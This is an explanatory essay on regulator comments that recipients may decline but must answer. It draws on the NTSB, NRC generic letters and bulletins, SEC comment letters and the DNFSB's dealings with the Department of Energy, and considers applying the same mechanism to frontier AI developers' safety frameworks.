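# Non-binding regulator comments with a duty to respond, in safety regulation and in the oversight of AI safety frameworks

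## Binding rules, voluntary codes and what lies between

A regulator that wants a firm to change a dangerous practice often writes to the firm, describing the problem and recommending a remedy, instead of ordering the change. Such a letter is a regulator comment, meaning a written finding, question or recommendation that an oversight body issues and the recipient may lawfully decline to follow. The comment carries weight because of a duty to respond, which is an obligation or a promise to consider the comment and answer it in writing, either by accepting it or by giving reasons for refusing.

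The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, makes recommendations that the Department of Transportation must answer but need not adopt. Under the US Code, the Secretary of Transportation must reply to each one within 90 days and state whether the Secretary intends to adopt all of it, part of it or none of it. Nuclear, financial and workplace regulators also send comments, though they usually have stronger powers as well, and there are now proposals to place the same duty to respond on the companies that build the most capable AI models.

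### Three tiers

Three questions help distinguish non-binding comments with a duty to respond from similar arrangements: what must the firm do, who checks, and what happens if the firm refuses?

A binding rule is a requirement that a regulator or court can enforce. An inspector or court checks whether a firm complies, and a firm that does not risks a fine, an order or a prosecution. Under Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, for instance, a minister can make health and safety regulations and specify who is guilty of an offence if someone breaches them.

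A voluntary code is a set of practices that firms adopt by choice, with no legal duty to follow them or to explain departures. Compliance is usually checked by the firm itself or by a trade association. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that AI companies can withdraw from such commitments at any time and for any reason, with minimal immediate repercussions. But Wildeford also points out that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that began as a promise and spread through an industry can later count against a firm that skipped it.

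Regulator comments sit between binding rules and voluntary codes. The firm must answer, or has promised to, and the body that wrote the comment reads the answer, but the firm need not do what the comment recommends. If the firm refuses and gives its reasons, the matter may end there, unless the regulator has a reserve power, which is a binding power, such as issuing an order or suspending a licence, that it can use if comments fail. Lawyers would class comments as soft law, the norms and official statements that are meant to guide conduct but that nobody can enforce directly. The term also covers much else, and Guzman and Meyer (2010) note in *International Soft Law* that scholars have not reached consensus on the concept, though it has been around for years.

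### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper on international agreements, offers a finer scale than the division between binding and voluntary rules. It describes rules along three dimensions, each of which can vary independently. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the people or states it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which third parties such as courts and agencies have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and possibly make further rules. Scoring each dimension as high or low gives eight combinations, which the paper ranks roughly, giving most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision.

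| Example | Tier | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statute capping emissions of a pollutant | Binding rule | High | High | High: courts interpret it, agencies enforce it |
| NTSB recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation | Regulator comment | Low on the substance, high on the reply | As high as the Board chooses to make it; the reply has a fixed deadline | Moderate: the Board investigates and recommends but does not decide |
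| Technical standard that firms choose to adopt | Voluntary code | Low | High | Low |

The classifications of the emissions cap and the technical standard follow Abbott and colleagues. The NTSB row applies their indicators to a kind of case they do not treat, since they were mostly thinking of treaties. A single entry under obligation does not fit this row because the Secretary has no duty to adopt the Board's recommendation but must meet several requirements in replying to it, including giving reasons for any refusal.

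Those reasons also matter on the delegation scale. Abbott and colleagues rank methods of settling disputes, and in the least legalised the parties bargain and "can accept or reject proposals without legal justification". A duty to respond leaves the recipient free to reject a comment but requires it to give reasons, which is a small step up the scale. The scale can't show whether that step makes much difference to safety, because Abbott and colleagues deliberately left effects out of their definition of legalisation. If the definition included compliance, nobody could ask whether legalisation improves compliance.

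### The five steps

The arrangement comes apart into five steps, which the NTSB's dealings with the Secretary illustrate fairly well.

1. The regulator gets information. The NTSB investigates accidents; other regulators inspect sites or demand reports.
2. The regulator comments. Here the comment is a safety recommendation.
3. The regulator receives a reply. If the Secretary accepts all or part of a recommendation, the reply must include a proposed timetable. If the Secretary refuses all or part, it must give detailed reasons. The Board publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free online database.
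4. The regulator checks what the recipient did. For recommendations about airline operations, the Secretary must report to Congress and the Board every year on the ones still unfinished, with a planned completion date and an explanation for any missed deadline. The report also covers the past year's refusals.
5. The regulator escalates or closes the matter. The NTSB has no order to issue at this point. It can repeat itself in public, and Congress has the list of refusals.

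US law writes the sequence out at greater length for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in the US Code's *Board recommendations* (2023).

Outsiders cannot see whether a recipient has met a duty merely to consider a comment. An internal Department of Transportation order, DOT (2026), imposes something like this duty by requiring the Secretary to ensure that every NTSB recommendation gets "prompt and full consideration". If the recipient must reply in writing, outsiders can read the reply, notice if it avoids the question, and check a year later whether the recipient kept to its timetable.

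### Replies the law requires and replies a firm has promised

A firm that fails to reply to a regulator's comments breaks the law if the law requires a reply, but only breaks a promise if the firm had volunteered to reply. People often confuse the two kinds of reply, and the letters can look identical.

If the law requires a reply to a regulator's comment, failing to reply is a breach, whatever the comment's merits. A legislator or litigant can object to the failure without first proving that the regulator was right. If the firm only promised to reply, the regulator can say publicly that it broke its promise, and can use a reserve power if it has one, but the failure itself gives the regulator nothing to enforce. The firm can also narrow or drop its promise.

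A legal duty to respond may not fall on a firm, and it may carry no penalty. The provision on NTSB recommendations binds a cabinet secretary, puts no duty to reply on airlines or manufacturers, and attaches no penalty to a late reply. The defence nuclear statute also binds a cabinet secretary, but that case is closer to a regulated firm because, under the DNFSB's *Enabling Legislation* (2016), the Secretary of Energy both operates and regulates the facilities. A legal duty to respond is stronger than a voluntary commitment, but how much stronger is a question for evidence.

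In US nuclear regulation, a licensee that answers the regulator by promising in writing to take a specific action has made a regulatory commitment, which is not itself a legal obligation. A firm can therefore have a strict duty to answer but no legal duty to do what it promised.

### Three close relatives

Comply or explain lets a firm depart from a code if it states publicly that it does so and why. The standard example is the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK body that oversees corporate reporting, writes for companies listed on the stock market. The code recommends, for instance, that the chair of a board serve no more than about nine years. A company that keeps its chair longer must explain why in its annual report. The code's provisions are optional, but the UK Listing Rules require a company to disclose any departure from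 them and give its reasons, according to *Corporate Reporting* (Flockhart, 2026), a law-firm note.

Comply or explain looks a lot like a duty to respond, and both kinds of explanation cover much the same things, such as the background, the rationale, the risks of the alternative, and when, if ever, the company means to comply. The two differ in who starts the exchange and who judges it. A code is written in advance for every listed company, and no official has examined a particular company's board and found something wrong with it. The FRC reads a random sample of 100 companies' reports to assess their quality, but it leaves shareholders to decide whether an explanation is satisfactory and to press the directors if it is weak. The FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024* contrasts this with the US regime for internal financial controls, which the Securities and Exchange Commission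 enforces. A regulator comment comes from someone who has examined the particular firm, and the reply goes back to that person, who is better placed than shareholders to tell a good reason from a bad one. Flockhart also reports a worry that some companies claim full compliance when they have departed from the code, which is harder to do when the regulator wrote the finding.

Firms do not have to respond to regulatory guidance, or tell anyone if they ignore it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, tells firms that they are free to take other action instead of following its guidance, but that those which follow it will normally be doing enough to comply with the law (HSE, 2024).

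Of the instruments related to non-binding comments, the UK's Approved Code of Practice comes closest to a binding rule. HSE approves such a code, with a minister's consent, to give practical advice on meeting an existing legal duty. Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, departing from the code is not in itself an offence. But if a prosecutor charges a firm with breaching the underlying duty and proves that it did not follow a relevant provision of the code, the court treats that part of the case as proved unless the firm shows that it met the law in some other way. For example, if a regulation requires an employer to keep a machine safe and the approved code recommends a monthly inspection, an employer who relies on sensors instead does not break the law by doing so. If prosecuted after an injury, though, that employer would have to persuade the court that the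 sensors were enough to keep the machine safe.

An Approved Code also makes a firm justify its departures, and a court can convict the firm if the justification fails, whereas a reply to a comment usually carries no such risk. But the code doesn't provide for any discussion beforehand, so the firm may run its sensors for ten years without anyone asking about them. A duty to respond brings out the firm's reasons early, when bad ones can still be addressed, though the firm may face little penalty for giving a bad reason.

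### The claim to test

Regulator comments with a duty to respond lie between voluntary codes and binding rules in legal force, but it doesn't follow that they secure more safety than the codes and less than the rules. A rule with a weaker legal form can have a greater effect. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten below their usual speed. They will slow down for that vague instruction but not for a precise limit of 55. The example is about precision, but there seems to be no reason why a less binding rule couldn't also have more effect than a more binding one.

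Comments would be shown to work better than voluntary codes if firms fixed a hazard after receiving a comment while similar firms, with only a code to follow, left the same hazard alone. Fewer accidents afterwards would be stronger evidence. A high acceptance rate would not be enough, because a regulator can raise it by recommending only what firms already plan to do, and a firm can accept a comment and then do nothing. The claim would fail if firms that received comments improved no faster than comparable firms that didn't. It would be weaker if comments worked only where the regulator also held a reserve power to issue binding orders, since much of the credit would then arguably belong to that power. Bodies like the NTSB, which can't issue such orders, are therefore especially informative. Regulators presumably write most often to the firms with the worst problems, so a comparison that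 doesn't adjust for this will make comments look useless or even harmful.

The comparison with binding rules has a cleaner test, at least in principle, because some measures begin as recommendations and later become rules. The content stays the same and mainly the legal status changes. If many firms adopt such a measure only once it is a rule, comments secure less than binding rules do. Accidents that followed a refused or postponed comment would be weaker evidence of this, because a rule on that exact point might not have existed in time.

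The case for binding rules over non-binding comments would be weaker if rules arrive years late or firms satisfy them only on paper. In *From Principles to Rules*, a study of how to regulate advanced AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that specific rules give firms more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. A comment can in theory keep up with a changing technology where a rule can't. Comments should therefore be compared with rules as regulators actually write and enforce them, including the years before a rule exists. Comparing them with an ideal rule would overstate the case for binding rules.

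### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing systems. Many of these companies have published an AI safety framework, a document setting out how the developer identifies severe risks (help with building a biological weapon, for example), tests its models for them and decides what safeguards are needed. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Around the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, Wildeford listed new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. These frameworks began as voluntary codes, which developers write and can rewrite, but lawmakers have since begun to attach duties to them, and the EU has its own Code of Practice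 for these models. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start by making high-level safety principles mandatory, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers meet them, and move towards specific rules later, partly because they think regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to prescribe those practices in detail. If they are right, a regulator could read a framework, comment on it and require an answer now, before it knows enough to write specific rules. Schuett and colleagues would still want a binding principle underneath, and they concede that anyone who rejects their assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules from the start.

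## How regulators make comments and what standing the comments have

Before a regulator sends a comment, its staff have to notice a problem, choose a standard to judge it by, and get a superior's approval to write. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors, has written procedures for these steps and a graded set of documents it can send afterwards.

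Much of the NRC's information is what it calls operating experience, meaning what the industry learns from running plants and from failures in them. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* (2025), the sources include companies' own reports of events, notices of defective parts, inspection findings, documents from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and reports from other countries. Staff are supposed to sort each item into one of two levels. Level 1 items seem neither important for safety nor likely to affect other plants, and staff email them to colleagues who have asked for them. Level 2 items may be important or widespread, so staff study them in depth and recommend a response. If a fuel pump on one plant's backup generator failed because a mechanic fitted it badly, that would probably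 be Level 1. If the pump's design were at fault and thirty other plants used it, staff would treat the failure as Level 2 and might write to all thirty.

### From information notice to order

A generic communication is a document that the NRC sends to a whole class of licensees. The NRC's internal directive on these documents, NRC (2009), covers six types, two of which deal with security threats. The other four appear below, followed by two stronger powers.

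| Instrument | Must the licensee reply? | Must it act? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | No | No, but the NRC expects it to check whether the problem could arise at its own plant | None |
| Regulatory issue summary | No, though staff may invite it to volunteer information | No | None; it sets out an NRC position |
| Generic letter | Yes, in writing | No; staff may request action | Covers the reply only |
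| Bulletin | Yes, in writing | No; staff may request urgent action | Covers the reply only, under section 50.54(f) |
| Request for information under 10 CFR 50.54(f) | Yes, under oath or affirmation | Only by supplying the information | A condition of the operating licence |
| Order | Yes, under oath or affirmation, normally within 20 days | Yes | Binding, subject to a hearing |

Staff may not use an information notice to impose requirements, interpret regulations or request anything, so a branch chief, a fairly junior manager, can approve work on one. The NRC uses regulatory issue summaries to state its positions to the industry. In Regulatory Issue Summary 2000-17 (NRC 2000), the agency told every reactor licensee that it accepted the industry's guidance on managing commitments and that licensees did not need to act or reply.

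NRC staff can use generic letters and bulletins to request repairs, analyses and new commitments. The two differ mainly in urgency. Staff publish a draft generic letter in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, allow at least 30 days (preferably 60) for public comment, and revise the letter in response. They skip that stage for bulletins, which they reserve for significant issues of great urgency, such as the cracked nozzles in reactor vessel heads covered by Bulletin 2001-01. A division director signs both. Under the directive, staff may not use a bulletin to request long-term actions. They also may not use one to require actions or commitments, so a company is as free to refuse a bulletin's requests as a generic letter's.

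The legal basis for the reply depends on the type of communication. According to the NRC's undated summary *Generic Communication Products*, a bulletin requires a response under section 50.54(f) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, but staff typically invoke that section for a generic letter only if they have failed to get the information by other means. The 2009 directive still makes a written response to a generic letter compulsory. A company that ignored a generic letter would presumably then receive a request under section 50.54(f).

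That section, which the NRC's *Conditions of licenses* reproduces, is a condition of every reactor operating licence. If the Commission asks, the licensee must submit signed statements under oath or affirmation, so that the Commission can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC has told licensees that the oath is mainly meant to make the signer more aware of the legal obligation to tell the truth. Unless the agency is only checking that a plant complies with existing requirements and commitments, it must prepare reasons why the possible importance for safety justifies the burden of answering, and a senior official must approve them. *Information requests*, in the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), has the same wording as of June 2026 for reactors licensed under the newer Part 53.

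A 50.54(f) request compels a licensee only to provide information, but NRC uses that information to decide whether to issue a binding order. NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation* describes staff using such requests when they have identified a potential problem and need to judge whether it is serious enough for an order. The licensee's answer may provide the evidence for an order against the licensee.

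An order, unlike a comment, is binding. Under the rules in eCFR's *Orders*, the Commission must allege either a violation or facts such as a potentially hazardous condition, so it can act against a plant that has broken no rule. The licensee must admit or deny each allegation and can demand a hearing. The Commission can make the order effective at once if public health, safety or interest requires it. A licensee can challenge that immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion", and NRC staff must then show adequate evidence. Unless the licensee consents, the Commission must also follow its rules on backfits, which restrict new requirements on plants it has already licensed.

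### Obligations, mandated documents and commitments

The burden test for information requests and the limits on backfits both depend on what a plant already has to do. The NRC calls this the plant's licensing basis, which consists of the requirements that apply to the plant and the company's written commitments. In SECY-98-224, *Staff and Industry Activities Pertaining to the Management of Commitments* (1998), NRC staff proposed sorting the contents of the licensing basis by how freely a company could change them. NRC (2000) repeated the scheme with three levels.

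1. Obligations are legally binding requirements in rules, orders and licences. The company needs the NRC's approval before it changes anything at this level.
2. Mandated licensing basis documents include the updated final safety analysis report (the plant's main account of its design and safety), the quality assurance programme, the security plan and the emergency plan. Regulations govern what these documents contain, how the company may alter them and which changes it must report.
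3. Regulatory commitments, the company's written promises, come last. The company controls them through its own administrative procedures, which should include telling the NRC about changes when appropriate.

The 1998 paper also had a bottom category for information outside the licensing basis, such as how a plant fixed a routine fault.

At the middle level, for example, a company could change its quality assurance programme within limits that the regulator had set in advance. According to the NRC's 2009 text, the company needed no approval for a change that did not reduce the programme's commitments. A change that did reduce them needed approval, but counted as accepted if the NRC made no decision within 60 days.

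When a company replies to a bulletin by promising a new inspection, the promise normally falls at the third level. If the company breaks it, staff can send a notice of deviation, which requests an explanation and is milder than a notice of violation. The promise still has some legal effect, because the backfit rule, as the NRC's 1998 paper quotes it, exempts changes needed to bring a plant into "conformance with written commitments by the licensee". Staff reasoned that the NRC could therefore order a company to do what it had promised without first doing the formal backfit analysis. A voluntary answer to a non-binding comment thus makes a later binding order easier to issue, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise as little as it can.

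Confusion over these levels caused some of the NRC's difficulties at the Maine Yankee and Millstone plants. Staff later ran a pilot in which they turned important commitments into licence conditions. They concluded that this imposed unwarranted administrative burdens, and planned to reserve licence conditions for matters such as significant safety issues. They thought the flexibility of commitments, and the flow of information they encouraged, outweighed the drawback that a company might not be legally bound to keep them. Their judgement deserves some weight because they had to run the system and cited audits of eight plants that had found only minor lapses, but they did not compare accident risk under the two arrangements.

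### The SEC's letters to companies

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, comments on one company's documents at a time. Its Division of Corporation Finance reviews a selection of filings against disclosure and accounting requirements, according to the SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018). EDGAR is the SEC's public database of filings. The standard is narrower than the NRC's, because staff check whether a company has properly informed investors about its business, not whether the business is well run.

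One examiner usually reads the filing and a second person reviews the examiner's work for consistency, according to the law firm Cooley's *Corp Fin summary of SEC review process*. The Division keeps its criteria for choosing filings secret. The letter gives the names and phone numbers of the staff responsible, and the SEC encourages companies to contact them if a comment is unclear. A typical letter gives the company 10 business days to respond. *Understanding the SEC Comment Letter Process* (2023), from the law firm Perkins Coie, advises companies to ask for more time if they need it. A company that thinks a comment is wrong can ask staff to reconsider. Further rounds may follow. *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*, from the accounting firm Deloitte, found that reviews from 2019 to 2023 took about 48 days on average. The average rose to 54 days in 2023, as staff and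 companies went through more rounds.

The force of a comment letter depends heavily on when it arrives. A company that wants to sell securities to the public files a registration statement. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process*, the company can ask the SEC to declare the statement effective, which allows the sale to proceed, once it has resolved all the staff's comments. Any unresolved comment therefore delays the sale. Comments on an annual report arrive after the report is published, so the SEC has no transaction to hold up, and the review ends with a letter confirming that it is complete. A company might therefore answer the same question much faster before a sale than after an annual report. If a registration statement is deficient enough, staff can decline to review it until the company has amended it.

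NRC generic communications mostly resemble the comments on annual reports, since they go to companies whose plants are already running. Commitments that a company makes while applying to change its licence are closer to the registration case, because the company is waiting for the NRC's approval.

Since May 2005 SEC staff have published their letters and the companies' replies. They originally waited at least 45 days after finishing a review, and SEC (2011) announced a cut to 20 business days from January 2012. The delay lets the two sides argue in private, knowing that their letters will be published. Perkins Coie advises companies to take the time to answer fully and to leave out anything they don't want made public. Publication probably makes replies more careful and more guarded. The NRC's 2009 directive likewise makes licensees' replies public records and instructs staff to document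 their evaluations in enough detail for the public to consider the reasoning.

### Where comments go wrong before anyone replies

A regulator's comments are limited by the information it has. SEC staff start from what the company has filed, so they can more easily question an odd figure than notice a missing fact. The NRC has inspectors at reactor sites, but it too can depend on what companies tell it. According to the NRC's 1998 paper, the agency's inspector general found in the Maine Yankee case that staff had relied on licensees for information about the licensing basis and had failed to track commitments. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US agency also needs approval from the White House budget office before it collects identical information from 10 or more respondents. The budget office has given the NRC standing clearances so that this does not hold up a safety request. A regulator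 with fewer than 10 firms to question would not need this approval.

Vague wording makes it harder for the two sides to agree later on what the company promised. According to the same 1998 paper, licensees and NRC staff both disagreed among themselves about which actions counted as commitments. The proposed solution was to label commitments clearly in company submissions and NRC evaluations. Clear wording would also help with questions. Almost any reply would satisfy a request to "consider the adequacy" of pump maintenance, but an evasive reply is easy to spot if staff ask when the company last replaced each pump's seals and what it found. The NRC's caution about legal force may lead its staff to use vaguer wording. Before the NRC issues most regulatory issue summaries, an internal committee's staff check the text for language that could give the appearance of a backfit. This protects companies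 from new requirements imposed informally, but it could make it harder for a plant manager to tell how worried the NRC is.

Minor points can crowd out serious ones. Between March 2019 and May 2024, NRC inspectors made 94 findings about emergency diesel generators in the lowest of four significance categories. Such findings are useful for spotting trends (the inspector general saw no continuous rise), but if every finding reached a company with the same urgency as a bulletin, the company would soon struggle to tell which ones were serious. The graded instruments help prevent this, as did a 1999 reform that required NRC staff to get senior managers to acknowledge an emerging issue early and to request information in tiers. The agency had already had trouble without such filters. Its old definition of a commitment included routine corrective actions, and staff found a tool for logging every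 commitment so burdensome that few used it.

The regulator's technical view may be mistaken, and the NRC has several layers of review to catch such errors. Senior managers must agree to the drafting of a generic letter, lawyers and enforcement staff review the text, and the Committee to Review Generic Requirements, an internal body, normally examines it both before and after public comment. The agency's outside advisers can ask for a briefing, and the commissioners hear of the letter before it goes out. The committee can, however, review a bulletin after the NRC has sent it, which seems a reasonable trade-off for speed.

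These checks apply mainly to comments that staff want to send. When staff decide against sending one, the formal procedure for operating experience is much lighter. Staff recommend closing the issue in a memorandum, and a branch chief decides with other managers whether to agree. An agency with this arrangement is more likely to notice that a letter is unnecessary than that a necessary one was never sent. The directive requires a review of each bulletin's or generic letter's effectiveness once it is closed, but assigns the review to the organisation that is responsible for the technical issue and prepared the document.

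### The operating experience programme in 2025 and 2026

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's 2025 audit examined the start of this process for one type of equipment, the 234 emergency diesel generators that power safety systems if a plant loses its outside electricity supply. It found that inspectors used operating experience effectively when inspecting the generators, but that the programme supplying that experience had problems. The formal instructions dated from 2019 and the staff handbook from 2011, and many of the handbook's links no longer worked. Staff told the auditors that they had not used the written procedure for resolving Level 2 issues since 2018. Many relied on informal instruction sheets and on what colleagues told them. The NRC had evaluated the programme every two years from 2006 to 2012, then stopped because of limited resources.

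Two groups of specialists, one electrical and one mechanical, are supposed to evaluate reports about the generators. Of the 14 people on the membership list, nine did not know they were members, one had left the agency in 2022, and another had never evaluated a report about the generators. Of the three who did know, one was new and awaiting training, one received emails with no guidance on what to do with them, and one could not recall any current guidance. The auditors could not find the groups' annual reports on the programme's internal site. The groups also had no formal route for sending evaluations back to the branch that runs both the operating experience programme and generic communications.

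The audit covered one kind of equipment and did not identify any missed hazards. But if the specialist who should have spotted a pattern never reads the reports, the NRC sends no comment, and its record of comments and replies does not show the omission.

In the audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General in turn gave the regulator comments and asked for a reply within 30 days. In the NRC's *Staff Response to Recommendations from OIG-25-A-10*, the staff agreed with all seven recommendations and set June 2026 as the target for most of them. The NRC's next reply, dated 7 July 2026, gave December 2026 as the new target for the recommendations on guidance, programme assessment and the specialist groups' procedures. Staff also reported that they had written new "how-to" sheets. The Office concluded that the sheets neither described how staff assess the significance of operating experience nor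 contained "any substantive content", and kept the related recommendation open.

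## The duty to respond

The NRC can make a reactor operator answer its questions because it issues the operator's licence. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at about 100 facilities where the US Department of Energy (DOE) does its nuclear weapons work and handles the resulting waste. The board cannot license these facilities, write regulations for the department or fine it, but it has a legal right to an answer.

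Congress created the Board in 1988. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had led lawmakers to question whether DOE could run the weapons complex safely without outside oversight. The Board has five seats for nuclear safety experts, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same party. It has about 110 staff, including resident inspectors at five of the ten active sites.

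### The statute, step by step

The Board's strongest instrument is a formal recommendation to the Secretary of Energy. Section 2286d of Title 42 of the US Code sets out what each side must then do and by when.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Send a draft recommendation with findings and data | Board | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Comment on the draft (optional) | Secretary | 30 days after receiving it; the Board may allow more |
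| Publish the final recommendation and invite public comments | Board | "Promptly"; the public then has 30 days |
| Accept or reject it in writing, in whole or in part | Secretary | 45 days after publication; the Board may allow up to 45 more |
| Comment on the Secretary's response | Public | 30 days after its publication |
| Reaffirm or revise any recommendation that the Secretary rejected | Board | None |
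| Make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to Congress | Secretary | 30 days after the Board's notice |
| Send an implementation plan for whatever the Secretary accepted | Secretary | 90 days after publication of the final decision; 45 more if the Secretary explains the delay to Congress |
| Complete the plan | Secretary | One year after sending it; otherwise a report to Congress with reasons and a new date |

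Without extensions, the deadlines from draft recommendation to plan add up to about six and a half months. This does not include the time the Board takes to publish a recommendation and answer a refusal.

Congress added the draft stage in 2013 so that the Secretary could comment before the Board finalised its text. DOE could use this stage to press the Board privately to weaken the text. But the Board must publish the Secretary's related correspondence with the final version, so outsiders can probably see much of what DOE asked for.

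The procedure is most demanding after a refusal, when the Board must either reaffirm its recommendation or revise it. The Secretary must then decide again, publish the reasoning and send it to committees in both houses of Congress. A Secretary who refuses twice and gives reasons each time has met every duty in the section.

Acceptance brings a heavier obligation, because the Secretary of Energy must then by law complete the implementation plan. A reactor company that makes a commitment to the NRC has no such legal duty. The exceptions are fairly wide, since the Secretary can report to the President and Congress that the budget makes a measure impracticable or that the measure would interfere with the annual requirements for the weapons stockpile. The statutory section sets no fine for missing a date, so the main penalty is having to explain the delay to Congress. Even so, the legal duty gives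 a cautious Secretary a reason to accept in guarded terms.

If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, both sides skip most of these steps. The Board still can't order anything, but it also sends its recommendation to the President, who hears the Secretary's view, decides whether to accept it, and gives Congress the reasons.

Most of the Board's comments are less formal than recommendations. DNFSB's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes staff issue reports, which the Board sends to DOE as letters, usually after a safety review at a facility. GAO counted 20 letters with technical reports on safety issues in fiscal year 2024, 10 of which required DOE to report back. The Board requires a report back from DOE under a different section of its statute from the one for recommendations, with no accept-or-reject decision and no second round. One of the letters questioned the design of a planned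 plutonium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The design assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire and leave before receiving any radiation dose. As of GAO's September 2025 review, the Board's latest recommendation was from January 2024. It concerned the transport of radioactive material around Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose safety analysis had left out accidents such as a vehicle going off a cliff.

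### Pantex, Savannah River and Recommendation 2020-1

In 2019 the Board recommended that DOE fix what it saw as safety defects at the Pantex Plant in Amarillo, Texas, where nuclear weapons are assembled and taken apart. By early September it was pressing DOE to formally accept or reject the recommendation by late that month, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019). Under section 2286d the Board could insist on a decision, so a promise to keep the matter under review would not have been enough.

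The Board used the weaker route in a later Pantex case. In October 2025 it sent DOE the results of an investigation into workers' allegations about quality checks on components that keep nuclear explosives safe. The Board listed 19 possible improvements and asked for a report and briefing by 15 April 2026. In July 2026 it was still waiting, and it had no procedure for making DOE accept or reject the improvements.

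DOE rejected the second recommendation outright. The Board had wanted better protection for workers at Savannah River's tritium facilities against fires, explosions and other accidents, Leone reported in September 2019 in *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety*. (Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons.) In October 2023 the Board, citing the rejection, asked DOE for a yearly report and briefing on its progress in upgrading safety systems there and in protecting nearby workers from accidents such as a fire started by an earthquake. The request suggests that DOE was making some improvements despite the rejection. The report due on 4 April 2026 had not arrived by July.

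Recommendation 2020-1 went through nearly the whole procedure. In August 2018 DOE had proposed changes to its main nuclear safety regulation, 10 CFR Part 830, under which contractors analyse a facility's hazards and DOE approves the controls. DOE wanted to end its yearly approval of updates to each facility's safety analysis and to remove the specific definitions of its hazard categories, which determine how much safety analysis a building needs. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) argued that the changes would erode the regulation while many of the buildings were ageing. DOE's backlog of deferred maintenance on working facilities had grown by 25 per cent between 2013 and 2017, to $5.9 billion. The Board asked DOE to keep the definitions, to keep the yearly approvals at least while it studied why they caused so much trouble, and to turn some of its optional guidance into requirements.

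The Board issued the recommendation on 21 February 2020 and published it on 13 March. The Secretary accepted part of it on 11 June, exactly 90 days after publication, the longest the statute allows even with an extension. DOE denied that its changes would weaken anything and published the final regulation on 19 October 2020, before the Board had answered the partial refusal. Section 2286d did not require DOE to wait. The Board reaffirmed and revised its recommendation on 1 June 2021, almost a year after the Secretary's response. The Secretary then had 30 days to make a final decision and took 99, according to the dates in the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021).

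In that decision, signed on 8 September 2021, Secretary Jennifer Granholm accepted the recommendation. The second round may have moved DOE from partial refusal to acceptance, but other explanations are at least as plausible. A new administration had taken office in January. The Board had also softened its request. In its revised text, it no longer asked DOE to keep the yearly approvals that the new regulation had abolished, and asked instead for periodic reviews under a DOE standard.

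Granholm's acceptance also contained a good deal of disagreement. She wrote that the existing regulations already gave adequate protection. She agreed to check whether DOE had put its less hazardous facilities in the right categories, but objected that the Board had not supplied enough data to justify the check and promised only to look at how DOE's standards handled the question. She accepted three changes to Part 830 with the caveat that DOE "cannot commit to a specific outcome in a future rulemaking", since the law on rulemaking would not permit it. For eight of the thirteen items, DOE left the steps to its implementation plan.

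DOE has since missed the plan's most important dates. The DNFSB (2026) told Congress on 6 January that three documents were overdue. A new order on nuclear safety and a standard for approving safety analyses had been due on 27 December 2024, more than three years after the acceptance. A revised standard on hazard categories had been due on 8 June 2025. DOE wrote in May 2025 that it could not estimate when it would finish until it better understood the effects of changes within the department. It had not proposed a revised plan.

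### The dispute over access

The Board needs access to information to make useful recommendations. In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which set out how its staff and contractors should deal with the Board and, according to Defense Daily, sharply limited the Board's access to contractors. At a public hearing that August, Board staff testified that they had struggled to get information since May, including material on a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and on safety problems at the laboratory's plutonium facility. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that DOE officials denied they were changing their approach to safety.

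In December 2019, Congress replaced the Board's right of "ready access" to facilities, staff and information with "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard category DOE assigns to a facility. The Board interprets this to mean that the Secretary may now refuse access only to people who lack the right security clearance or do not need the access for their work. The Board must report to Congress every six months on written requests that the Secretary has refused. Congress barred the Board from publishing protected information, including records of DOE's internal deliberations, which implies that the Board is entitled to see those records.

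DOE replaced the order in 2020 with Order 140.1A, in which it acknowledged the Board's right to this material. The two agencies still interpreted the new order differently, so in February 2022 they signed a memorandum of understanding to resolve the disagreement. The memorandum seems to have worked for some time. On 1 July 2025 the DNFSB (2025) told Congress it had no refusals to report for the previous six months.

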